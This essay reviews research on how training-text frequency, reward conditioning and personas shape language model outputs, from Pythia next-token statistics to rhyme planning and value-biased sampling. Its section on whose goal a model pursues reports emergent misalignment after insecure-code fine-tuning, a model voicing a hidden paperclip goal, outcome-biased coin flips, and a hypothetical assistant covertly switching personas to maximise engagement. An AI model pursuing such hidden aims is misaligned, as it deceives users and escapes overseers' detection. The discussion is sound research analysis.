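When a model's training text is public, we can compare its probabilities directly with counts from that text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) did this for the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. The measure was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For example, if one distribution gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 80%, 15% and 5%, the total variation is 0.2.

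Most long contexts occur only once, so Izzo included many common ones in a sample of about 84,000. For the best-matched fifth of the sample, the total variation was at most 0.0056. These contexts are mostly templates and fragments of code that nearly always continue in the same way. The match is worst for contexts that occur once or twice, such as "there are some pretty serious challenges, like". The text has a single continuation for that phrase, while the model spreads its probability over many. The model's prediction is the better one here, because the writer could easily have continued differently.

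Even after a model has seen thousands of examples of a varied context, its probabilities can be far from the frequencies in the text. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-weight model matched the counts worst where the text was most varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between variety and mismatch. For example, a line of program code that introduces a new variable name appears 14,151 times, yet the total variation between the model's probabilities and the text's frequencies was 0.79, and the model's probabilities were even more spread out than the text's. The match was better for longer contexts.

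Chance in training explains only part of this. When Izzo compared separately trained copies of the same model, copies of the larger models differed less from each other than from the counts. A network's output layer also restricts which distributions it can produce, but probabilities fitted directly to the sample under the same kind of restriction came much closer to the counts than any of the models did. The rest must come from something else in how these networks learn and generalise.

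### Changing the frequencies

The comparisons so far involve contexts or tasks that differ in more than frequency. Rare tasks may also be harder, and shuffled sentences are odd in other ways. To find out whether frequency is a cause, researchers have to change the text and see whether the output changes.

The Pythia models provide a rough experiment of this kind, since each size comes in two versions, one trained on the full text and one trained with duplicate documents removed. According to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), removing the duplicates weakened the correlation between the models' probabilities and scores based on counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The experiment is rough because removing duplicates changes many frequencies at once.

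In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed one kind of association at a time. They invented 100 people in 50 pairs and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some sentences linked the person to one institution, some to another, and the rest gave a neutral fact. At the lowest dose, each institution appeared in two of a person's 40 sentences. At the highest dose, one institution appeared in 28 and the other still in two, and these counts were swapped for the other member of the pair. Since everyone had 40 sentences at every dose, the dose changed how often a person appeared with one of the institutions but not how often the person appeared overall.

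They then trained three existing models of about 3 billion weights further on these sentences, adjusting only the last four layers and the final normalisation. The test prompt described both members of a pair and asked which one met certain conditions. Both descriptions mentioned the same institution, so it didn't help identify the right person. But if frequency has an effect, the wrong person should become more probable when that institution is the one training had linked to them.

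Tong and colleagues measured the wrong name's advantage as its average log-probability per token minus the right name's, and compared prompts that mentioned one institution with prompts that mentioned the other. With equal exposure, changing the institution made almost no difference. At the highest dose, the advantage rose by 0.06 for Llama-3.2, 0.23 for Qwen2.5 and 0.56 for Ministral-3. If these are natural logarithms, the odds of the wrong name rose by about 7%, 26% and 76% per token. The effect generally grew with the dose, and the fitted slope was positive in all nine runs. These are modest shifts for a fourteenfold difference in exposure, and the reported figures don't show how often the wrong name became more likely than the right one.

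In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied grammar instead of facts. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but avoid "donated the library the books", although "gave the library the books" is fine. One explanation, called entrenchment, is that people hear "donate" so often overall that they hesitate to use it in new ways. Another, called statistical preemption, is that they keep hearing the first form where the second would have worked equally well, and conclude that the second is wrong.

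These explanations depend on different frequencies, and language models fit the second better. Guo and colleagues compared verbs that were equally common overall, only some of which had a single dominant alternative to the unusual form. For verbs with such an alternative, the log loss of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights was 2.36 bits per word higher on the unusual form than on the usual form, compared with 0.91 bits higher for the other verbs.

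They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million weights, on 5,000 sentences that changed how often ten verbs appeared in each form. If the model's preference is just the logarithm of the ratio between the two forms' counts, then tripling one form should move the preference exactly as far as tripling the other, in the opposite direction. The table shows this prediction for a hypothetical verb whose usual form starts out twice as common as the other, next to the average shifts that Guo and colleagues measured.

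| Change to the text | New ratio, usual to unusual | Predicted shift in log₂ ratio | Measured shift (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form tripled | 6 to 1 | +1.58 | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally common | 1 to 1 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| Unusual form tripled | 2 to 3 | −1.58 | −0.29 |

The measured shifts are averages over all the words in a sentence, so only their relative sizes can be compared with the prediction. All three shifts are in the predicted direction, and verbs whose frequencies didn't change showed almost no shift. But tripling the unusual form had less than half the effect of tripling the usual one, and less effect than making the two equally common, a pattern that simple counting can't produce.

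Guo and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign of preemption, in which an established form suppresses its rival more than the rival can weaken it. They concede that earlier training may be responsible, because the usual forms already dominated it and the new sentences had to counteract them. Earlier training can't be the full explanation, because equalising the forms also went against the earlier pattern and had a larger effect. It is hard to conclude more from only ten verbs in a small model. In either case, the preference depends on both frequency and what the model had learned before.

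### Common tokens and missing answers

A different kind of experiment leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal state. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at factual questions that models with 1 to 8 billion weights got wrong. Just before choosing a token, a model has an internal state h, which is a long list of numbers, and each token v has a list w(v) of the same length. The token's score is their inner product:

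score(v) = h · w(v)

Ruscio and Thompson averaged the model's state over many questions and calculated the score this average would give each token. Common tokens tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 between score and log-frequency. In 67% to 82% of the failures, the average state already favoured the wrong token that the model chose. Common tokens therefore seem to start with an advantage.

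To test whether this advantage causes the errors, they added up the lists w(v), weighting each by how far its token's frequency was above or below average. The sum, scaled to length 1, is the direction r that best matches token frequency. They removed this direction from the state by replacing h with h − (h · r)r. This recovered the right token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. In five Qwen3 models, removing r did no better than a random change. Raising the state's support for the correct token to a level typical of successful answers recovered that token in 83% to 92% of failures.

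The second result is limited because the experimenters had to know the right answer to push the model towards it, and most of the complete answers were still wrong. But together, the two results suggest why removing the frequency advantage helps so little. For example, if the right token scores 10 and the wrong token scores 13, with 1 of those 13 points coming from being common, removing that point still leaves the wrong token ahead by 2.

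This is strong evidence against the idea that models get facts wrong mainly because they prefer common tokens. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of text frequency that matters for prediction, which is how often an answer follows a given kind of question. If a person's birthplace is given only twice in the training text, the correct answer may have weak support for that reason, and removing a general preference for common tokens would not strengthen it. Earlier studies that Ruscio and Thompson cite found that factual accuracy depends strongly on how popular a subject is and how much training text mentions it.

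### Grammar with rare words

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, separated these two roles of frequency in grammar. They adapted an existing test in which a model should give the grammatical sentence in a pair, such as one with "this book", a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, with "these book". For each of 67 types of contrast, they generated 1,000 pairs with common words, 1,000 with rare words and 1,000 with very rare ones. One pair with rarer words contrasts "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" with the same sentence using "these".

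From the most common words to the rarest, the sentences' average log-probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes the probability about 13 times lower. The models' preference for the grammatical sentence hardly changed. Across seven base models, accuracy was 76% to 79% with common words and only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare ones. Most of the word combinations in the rarest set, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large reference corpus of American English, so a model that depended on having seen them should have done much worse.

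The average loss was small, but it varied widely between types of grammar. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement held up when words were rare, and sometimes improved. But when White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell by 15 points on one test of passives, by 14 on verbs that can drop their object, and by 8.5 on pronouns that must match a noun's gender. In one pair, the model has to prefer "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced". To do that, it must have learned from examples of those particular verbs that "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. Agreement follows a rule that the model can learn from other verbs.

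People find some of these sentences difficult too. On a sample of contrasts where the models had done worse with rarer words, three native speakers chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones, excluding pairs they couldn't decide. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three had judged as intended, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so ambiguous sentences explain only part of the decline.

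### Frequency as one cause among several

The experiments by Tong and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues are the best evidence that text frequency causes a model's preferences, because they started from the same model each time and changed only the text. They used small models and added a few thousand sentences, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size in pretraining. The evidence is weaker for the large commercial models because nobody outside the companies can count or change what was in the training text.

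Neither experiment varied reward, so neither can rule out an effect of reward separate from that of frequency. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 on second-letter words suggests that there is one. Training with reward may have strengthened a procedure that works equally well for common and rare tasks, provided the model already carried it out correctly some of the time. But o1 differed from GPT-4 in other ways, and its training may have included more puzzles of this kind. A reward model can also be biased toward common text, in which case training with reward would pass on some of that bias.

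The prompt can outweigh both. When Hu and colleagues put full profiles of the two scientists in the prompt, there were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the worst error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%. The associations from training hadn't changed, but the model no longer had to rely on them to find the deciding fact.

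## Can a model trained only to predict produce goal-directed text?

How often people write a given reply depends partly on what they want. Suppose 60% of the people who answer "Is my poem good?" are encouragers, who want to please the poet and always write "It is lovely". The other 40% are editors, who want to improve the poem. They write "It needs work" three-quarters of the time and "The second line does not scan" the rest of the time. Together the two groups produce the familiar 60/30/10 split, and a model could match it without distinguishing between them.

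Now suppose the person answering has just corrected a comma in the poet's message, which half of editors do but only one encourager in twenty. The best prediction averages over the possible goals g, weighting each by how likely it is given the text so far:

P(reply | text) = Σ P(g | text) × P(reply | text, g)

Out of 100 people, 20 editors and 3 encouragers would correct the comma, so the probability that this person is an editor is 20/23, or 87%. The probabilities of the three replies are now 13%, 65% and 22%. The replies follow a corrected comma at those same frequencies, so a model that infers the goal has a lower log loss than one that always predicts 60%, 30% and 10%.

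### Inferring what a writer wants

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can better predict the rest of a document if it works out the writer's beliefs and goals, even though training text doesn't label them. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of what a writer believes, wants and intends, and that these representations influence what the model writes.

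A toy experiment illustrates both claims. Andreas generated an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas then trained a small network on these articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type of author, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

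Andreas cites a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable and predicted ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints.

An attitude to a product is a very simple intention, but current base models can handle more complicated ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story given to the model, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference that hurts her chances.

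A human writer usually has a goal before starting to write, but a model's text can acquire one by chance. Without a corrected comma as evidence, the word "It" leaves a 2/3 probability that the person is an encourager. The model then continues as an editor if the software draws "needs", which only an editor could write here, and as an encourager if it draws "is".

### The simulator view

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the model from the characters in its text. It compares a model such as GPT to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of both rocks and people with plans. The essay calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra. A character can have a goal without the simulator sharing it, and the next prompt can produce a character with the opposite goal.

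The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" states that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own abilities. Better prediction therefore doesn't mean better pursuit of goals. A model that predicts weak chess players perfectly will reproduce their blunders. Similarly, ambitious villains in stories usually make a fatal mistake near the end, so a model that writes a villain's plan will tend to include the mistake, even if it could have written a plan that works.

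*Simulators* attributes to the writer Gwern the view that people who spend long enough using a model trained only to predict come to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. The essay answers that this adds a hypothesis without evidence. An agent that valued accurate prediction should try to make text easier to predict, but pretraining gives no credit for doing so.

A commenter on a post by gwern argues that training on existing text makes a model less goal-directed than reinforcing its own samples would, because the log loss mainly requires it to cover every possibility. But the commenter adds that the model still has to simulate goal-directed writers to do this well, so some goal-directed reasoning remains. This fits the poem example, in which the model has to represent the editor's goal but gives it only as much weight as the text supports.

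### Asking for a high score

In reward-conditioned prediction, the model learns to predict text labelled with its score. A user can then ask for a goal directly by supplying a high score and letting the model continue. The reward appears only as part of the text, and the training objective is still the log loss.

Suppose the training data contains 100 recorded games. Players chose move A in 80 games and won 20 of those games, and chose move B in the other 20 and won 15. A model that predicts the move without knowing the result gives B a probability of 20%. Of the 35 games that ended in a win, 15 began with B, so a model continuing a game labelled as a win gives B a probability of about 43%. A player that maximises its chance of winning always chooses B, because B wins 75% of the time and A wins 25%.

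Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula:

P(move | win) = P(move) × P(win | move) / P(win)

For B, this is 0.20 × 0.75 / 0.35 = 0.43. The first factor is B's old frequency, and the ratio 0.75 / 0.35 is how much the move improves the chance of success. B wins three times as often as A, so asking for a win triples B's odds relative to A. But A was four times as common to begin with, so it remains the more likely move.

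| Way of choosing | Probability of B | Games won, if the rest is chance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 20% | 35% |
| Prediction given a win | 43% | 46% |
| Maximising | 100% | 75% |

The last column assumes that dice or an opponent decide the game after the move. If the result depends only on the player's own later moves, the model would still open with A 57% of the time but would win every game, because it chooses those later moves from winning games too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove more generally that, in an environment without chance, a model that has learned the data perfectly achieves the best possible score if the user asks for that score and the data contains examples of it.

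Repetition reduces the influence of frequency. If the model is repeatedly asked for a win and trained on the records of the games it then plays, the odds of B triple each round, so its probability rises from 43% to 69% and then to 87%. The commenter on gwern's post expects the same effect from repeatedly training a model on its own samples, which improves quality and reduces variety.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the method works with a network of the same type as GPT. At each step of a recorded game, the network received the current situation and the total reward still to come, and it learned to predict the action. In one test, an agent could succeed at a door only if it had picked up a key two rooms earlier. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random games, the network succeeded 94.6% of the time when given the total reward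 of a successful game. A network trained to imitate all the games succeeded 1.6% of the time.

A predictor can outperform the players it learned from, and *Simulators* cites this work as proof, but here the data already contained the solution. Chen and colleagues got 95.1% by plain imitation of only the successful games, so in this test, asking for success worked about as well as discarding the failures. Across their other tasks, the network's scores closely followed the scores they requested. When they requested a mediocre score, the same weights produced mediocre play, which suggests that the aim came from the label.

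Asking for a high score can also lead to bad choices. Suppose, adapting an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, that one action always earns 0.9 points, while another earns the maximum of 1 point one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If the user asks for 1 point, the model always takes the second action, because every record with a score of 1 contains that action, and it averages only 0.1 points.

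Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that more data doesn't solve this problem. In their gambling game, one action always earns 1 point, and another sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the games that earned exactly 1 point came from the gamble, so a model asked for 1 point gambles a third of the time, however many games it was trained on. To remove the effect of luck, they group similar ways of playing and label each game with its group's average score. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) instead keeps the original scores and estimates the best one to ask for in each situation.

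In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence of a 3.3-billion-token training text with a classifier for offensive content and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to predict the marked text. When prompted with the "good" marker, the model produced samples with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on unmarked text. Introducing the markers only in a later fine-tuning stage reduced offensive content much less.

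The marked model had also learned to write the offensive sentences and could presumably produce them after the "bad" marker. After "good", it reproduces the frequencies found among sentences that scored well. Another comment on gwern's post points out that a reward in text doesn't have to look like "REWARD: +10". Ordinary web text contains similar markers that nobody added for training, such as star ratings, prizes and vote counts. A prompt that describes an answer as expert or highly rated may therefore work as a weak request for a high score.

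### Planning ahead within a text

To pursue a goal over a whole sentence, a writer has to choose early words that suit later ones. Next-token probabilities can reflect this, because an early word may be more likely before one ending than another. Suppose a rhyming line that begins "His hunger was" ends in "rabbit" 60% of the time and in "habit" 40% of the time. If the next word is "like" in 70% of the lines that end in "rabbit" and 10% of the lines that end in "habit", the probability of "like" should be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. With enough examples of this exact opening, a model could learn this probability without representing any ending. For a new opening, it may have to work out the likely endings first.

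Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, point out that a model of a purposeful writer must either look ahead or store the results of doing so, the way a speed-chess player relies on trained intuition. Storing them may take a very large network and a lot of data, and Du and colleagues note that standard training does not favour explanations in terms of goals.

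In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a simple task on which next-token training fails to teach planning. Several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead. With teacher forcing, the model sees the correct first step before it predicts the second, so it can get all the later steps right by following the path it is already on. It learns to follow a path but not how to choose the right one. Its accuracy was 50% with two paths, 20% with five and 5% with twenty, the same as guessing the first step. Thankaraj and colleagues then changed some training examples so that a later part of the path appeared before the first step. Accuracy rose to 100% in all three cases, still with next-token training. Whether prediction teaches planning therefore depends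 partly on the order of information in the training text.

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. They broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

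When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model instead wrote a line that led up to "habit" and dropped the comparison with "like". When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended in the added word 70% of the time, usually after wording that suited it. In the carrot poem, such changes worked only when made at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the method may have failed to detect a plan.

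This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do so in pretraining. Haiku had also been fine-tuned, and training with reward could have directly reinforced early words that lead to a good rhyme.

Base models provide a better test. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, nearly all in both a base and an instruction-tuned version. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they added the difference for "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

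Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepared for its ending. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in that word again. In every model, including base versions, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so pretraining seems to be enough for some preparation. Instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions.

It is less clear that these models store a plan. Adding "-ight" activity to the last word of the first line may just change which sound the model retrieves when it later produces the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But replacing that state affected the rhyme only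 in Gemma 3 27B. The other models kept referring back to the rhyme word itself. Reading the information alone would have suggested that all of them had a plan at the line break.

Results also vary with the model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no planning when Gemma 2 2B wrote the rabbit couplet, and suggests that the model combined cues from sound and theme only at the end of the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing rhyme features altered the final word in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to predict. Those models seem to have selected an ending early without writing towards it.

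### Whose goal is it?

The main objection to calling any of this goal-directed is that the goal belongs to the writer the text depicts, such as David, who wants the job, and not to the network that predicts his behaviour. Andreas accepts this for the encyclopedia network, which can imitate each type of author but has no consistent beliefs of its own.

Marks and colleagues extend the simulator view to finished assistants. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay similarly describes the network as having one part that simulates authors and another that determines which author to simulate.

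The account predicts which continuations should become more likely. Suppose training reinforces only the reply "It needs work", until its probability reaches 67.5%. If training does this by making the model more likely to write as an editor, the share of editors must rise from 40% to 90%. The probability of the remark about scansion then rises from 10% to 22.5%, although training never rewarded it. If training instead strengthens only the one reply, the other two become less likely in proportion, and the probability of the remark about scansion falls to about 5%.

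In fine-tuning experiments cited by Marks and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. These results make sense if training changes the character the model infers, because a person who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious, while one who adds them on request is just following instructions.

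A selected character can also have goals that nobody rewarded. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training encouraged this. Making paperclips is a standard goal for dangerous AI in the stories and essays the model learned from, so the model more likely gave that answer because it is a common continuation.

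While the Assistant is speaking, the text would be much the same whether a goal belonged to the character or to the network. A network that had the goal of winning an argument would favour the same sentences as one writing as a character who wanted to win. The difference should appear when the model writes as another character or predicts an event that no character controls. For example, if the network had its own preference for praise, editors in its stories should give more praise than editors normally do.

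Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides the Assistant's next task. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, the model gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

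The base model's answer is what we would expect from prediction, since the user has no control over a fair coin. The finished model's preference affected text outside the Assistant's turn, so later training did more than teach it how one character speaks. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits may be carrying over into other text. The coin-flip results are consistent with all three. In most text outside a conversation, finished models still behave much like base models. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a data file.

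A model could also pursue an outcome that none of its characters wants. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. Each reply would fit the character who gives it, so no single reply would reveal the aim. To detect it, an observer would have to look at which characters appeared and when, and check whether those choices kept leading to longer conversations with different users.

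## Do models lean towards the ideal rather than the average?

When people are asked for the first number that comes to mind for daily hours of television, they tend to give a lower number than they think is average, presumably because they think less would be better. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that language models do much the same. In their theory, first presented in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), a sampled answer has a descriptive part, which reflects what is usual, and a prescriptive part, which pulls it towards what the model treats as ideal. If they are right, models' answers differ from what is usual in a consistent direction, and training with reward is an obvious possible cause.

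### The human studies

The theory comes from psychology. Bear and Knobe (*Normality*, 2017) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. Some estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal amount and the rest gave a "normal" amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours a day for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount was on the ideal side of the average for 75% of the quantities, and between the average and the ideal for 70%. In another study, people saw 100 examples of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. The grades shifted the length that people considered normal towards the ideal, but not their estimates of the average length.

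Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020), in *What Comes to Mind?*, studied the first answer people think of. They showed 1,200 participants 100 amounts of an invented activity called flubbing, each with a health grade, and asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers were above participants' estimates of the average when large amounts had the best grades, and below them when small amounts did. When the best grades were near the middle, there was no clear difference. The best-fitting formula multiplies how common an amount is, p(x), by an exponential of how good it is, v(x):

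P(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(v(x))

Suppose 20% of people watch two hours of television a day, 50% watch four and 30% watch six, and these amounts are rated 1, 0 and −1 for how good they are. Multiplying each percentage by e raised to its rating (2.72, 1 and 0.37) and rescaling gives 47%, 43% and 10%, which lowers the average answer from 4.2 hours to 3.2. Preference training with a penalty for straying from the starting model has an optimum of the same form, with reward in place of the rating, so reward could in principle make a model lean towards the ideal.

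### The glubbing experiment

Sivaprasad and colleagues adapted the flubbing study for GPT-4. Their prompt described a fictitious hobby called glubbing and listed the hours 100 people spent on it, averaging about 45, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each. They then asked GPT-4 for the first number of hours that came to mind. In one version, doctors recommend glubbing and the highest numbers have the best grades. In another, doctors warn against it and the lowest numbers do. In the control prompt shown in the paper, the best grades are near the middle.

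Across a hundred runs of each version, the mean sample was 46.7 when high values had the best grades, 36.5 when low values did and 45.0 in the control. When the researchers asked for the average instead, GPT-4's answers stayed near 45 in every version, so the model could estimate the average but still gave a different number as its sample. Random grades produced no significant shift, so the doctors' advice alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause one. The lean persisted when the researchers told GPT-4 to make sure that the sample followed the distribution, with mean samples of 47.8 and 42.9.

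The downward shift of 8.5 hours is five times the upward shift of 1.7, and the human formula doesn't predict this difference from the grades alone. If the hours follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each extra hour adds b to the value, the formula moves the mean by bσ². Reversing the grades changes only the sign of b, so the two shifts should be equal and opposite. The prompts' wording may explain the difference, because one mentioned "serious health risks" while the other described only benefits, and a serious risk may count for more.

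The imbalance varies with the average and the model, however. When Sivaprasad and colleagues repeated the test with six different averages, the larger shift was upward in four cases. With an average of 445, for example, the mean sample was 489 when high values had the best grades and 442 when low values did. Mistral-7b and Mixtral 8x7B gave mean samples of about 54 when high values had the best grades. When low values did, their samples averaged 46 and 47, slightly above the average instead of below it. The grades clearly influence the answers, but the theory doesn't explain why the influence is so uneven.

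Since glubbing is an invented hobby, the models can't have learned how many hours people usually spend on it. They may still have learned how people write about amounts. Writers probably mention large amounts of an activity more often after praising it than after warning against it. People also lean towards the ideal when asked this kind of question, so a model that predicts people well should do the same.

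### Five hundred real concepts

For a broader test, Sivaprasad and colleagues chose 500 real concepts, from hours of sleep in a night to graffiti incidents in a city in a month. In separate prompts, they asked GPT-4 for the average A, the ideal I and a sample S. They measured the drift of the sample as

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. For hours of television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so α was 0.11.

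A binomial test then uses only the number of positive drifts, not their sizes. For GPT-4, 304 of 444 samples, or 68%, fell on the ideal side. If each side were equally likely, the chance of a count this high would be far below one in a billion.

The same test on Llama models compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
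|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70b | 0.726 | 0.777 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.608 | 0.716 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.539 (not significant) | 0.607 |

The base version of Llama-3-70b already has about four fifths of the tuned version's lean, measured as the excess over one half. The proportion is half for Llama-3-8b and about a third for Llama-2-7b. Much of the lean is therefore present before any training with reward, at least in the Llama-3 models. Reward may not explain all of the rest, because instruction tuning also includes next-token training on example answers. Sivaprasad and colleagues describe the origin of the lean as under-explored. In the 2024 version of their paper, they suggest that models may have acquired some internal notion of value or goals from predicting large amounts of text.

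### Passing the test without an ideal

The published answers show a serious problem with this test. Sivaprasad and colleagues list GPT-4's answers for the 40 concepts that come from the human study. At temperature zero, every sample was between 2 and 4, and 30 of the 40 were exactly 3. They included 3 hours of sleep a night, 3 minutes of social media a day and 4 calories a day.

The researchers also ran these concepts at a temperature of 0.8 and kept the 36 that gave consistent results. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side for 24 of them, and they count this as significant evidence of a lean. But a program that answered 3 to every question would have been on the ideal side for 26. Most of the concepts are things people would like less of, such as lies, exam cheating and minutes on hold, and most of their averages are well above 3, so almost any small number counts as a lean towards the ideal.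 If GPT-4 also defaulted to small numbers on the rest of the 500 concepts, many of the 304 positive results may have nothing to do with ideals. The base models could also default to small numbers simply because they are common in text.

A model could also pass this test just by giving sensible numbers. Most people get no parking tickets in a year and a few get many, so the most common number is below the average, and so is the ideal. A model that always gave the most common number would appear to lean towards the ideal. Random draws can lean the same way. For example, if a quantity follows an exponential distribution, 63% of draws fall below the mean. The binomial test should compare the results with the split expected from such a distribution, not an even split.

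A model's typical sample can differ from the average it reports even when no answer is better than another. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it gave the correct 70/30 split when asked to describe the distribution. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls.

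This may also explain part of the difference between base and tuned models. In OLMo-2, whose full training process is public, Jang and colleagues found that the total variation distance between requested and actual distributions rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after training with verifiable rewards. If a model's usual answer is on the ideal side of the average, making its answers less varied will put more of them there, even if its estimate of the ideal hasn't changed.

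A case study on illness is less open to the objection about small numbers. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 sets of symptoms and asked for recovery times, and 26 of 35 samples leaned towards the ideal. For wheezing with a tight chest, the average was 6.5, the ideal 3.7 and the sample 6.0. The samples mostly stayed close to the averages, so GPT-4 wasn't just giving a default number. Sivaprasad and colleagues worry that such optimistic estimates could harm patients. But some of the differences from the average are tiny and may come from rounding. For sudden numbness with confusion, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.5, and both the ideal and the sample were 12.

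The glubbing experiment avoids most of these problems, because reversing the grades moved GPT-4's samples in the opposite direction while the average stayed the same. It provides better evidence that value affects the answer than the much larger survey of real concepts does.

### Recommended amounts in text

For real concepts, text frequency may explain a lean towards the ideal, because how often people mention an amount doesn't match how often it occurs. An article on sleep is likely to mention the recommended eight hours, however long its readers sleep. Suppose people sleep seven hours on average, but 70% of the sentences that mention a number of hours recommend eight, and the other 30% report seven. A model that matched these frequencies would answer "eight" most of the time. If asked for the average, it could still correctly answer "seven", because different numbers follow the word "average"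 in text. The model's sampled answers would lean towards the ideal because writers prefer to mention it, even if the model had no preference.

The wording of the questions makes this more likely. The sample and ideal questions about television both use the phrase "for a person to watch in a day", whereas the average question is about how many hours a person "watches". The sample question can therefore easily sound like a request for advice.

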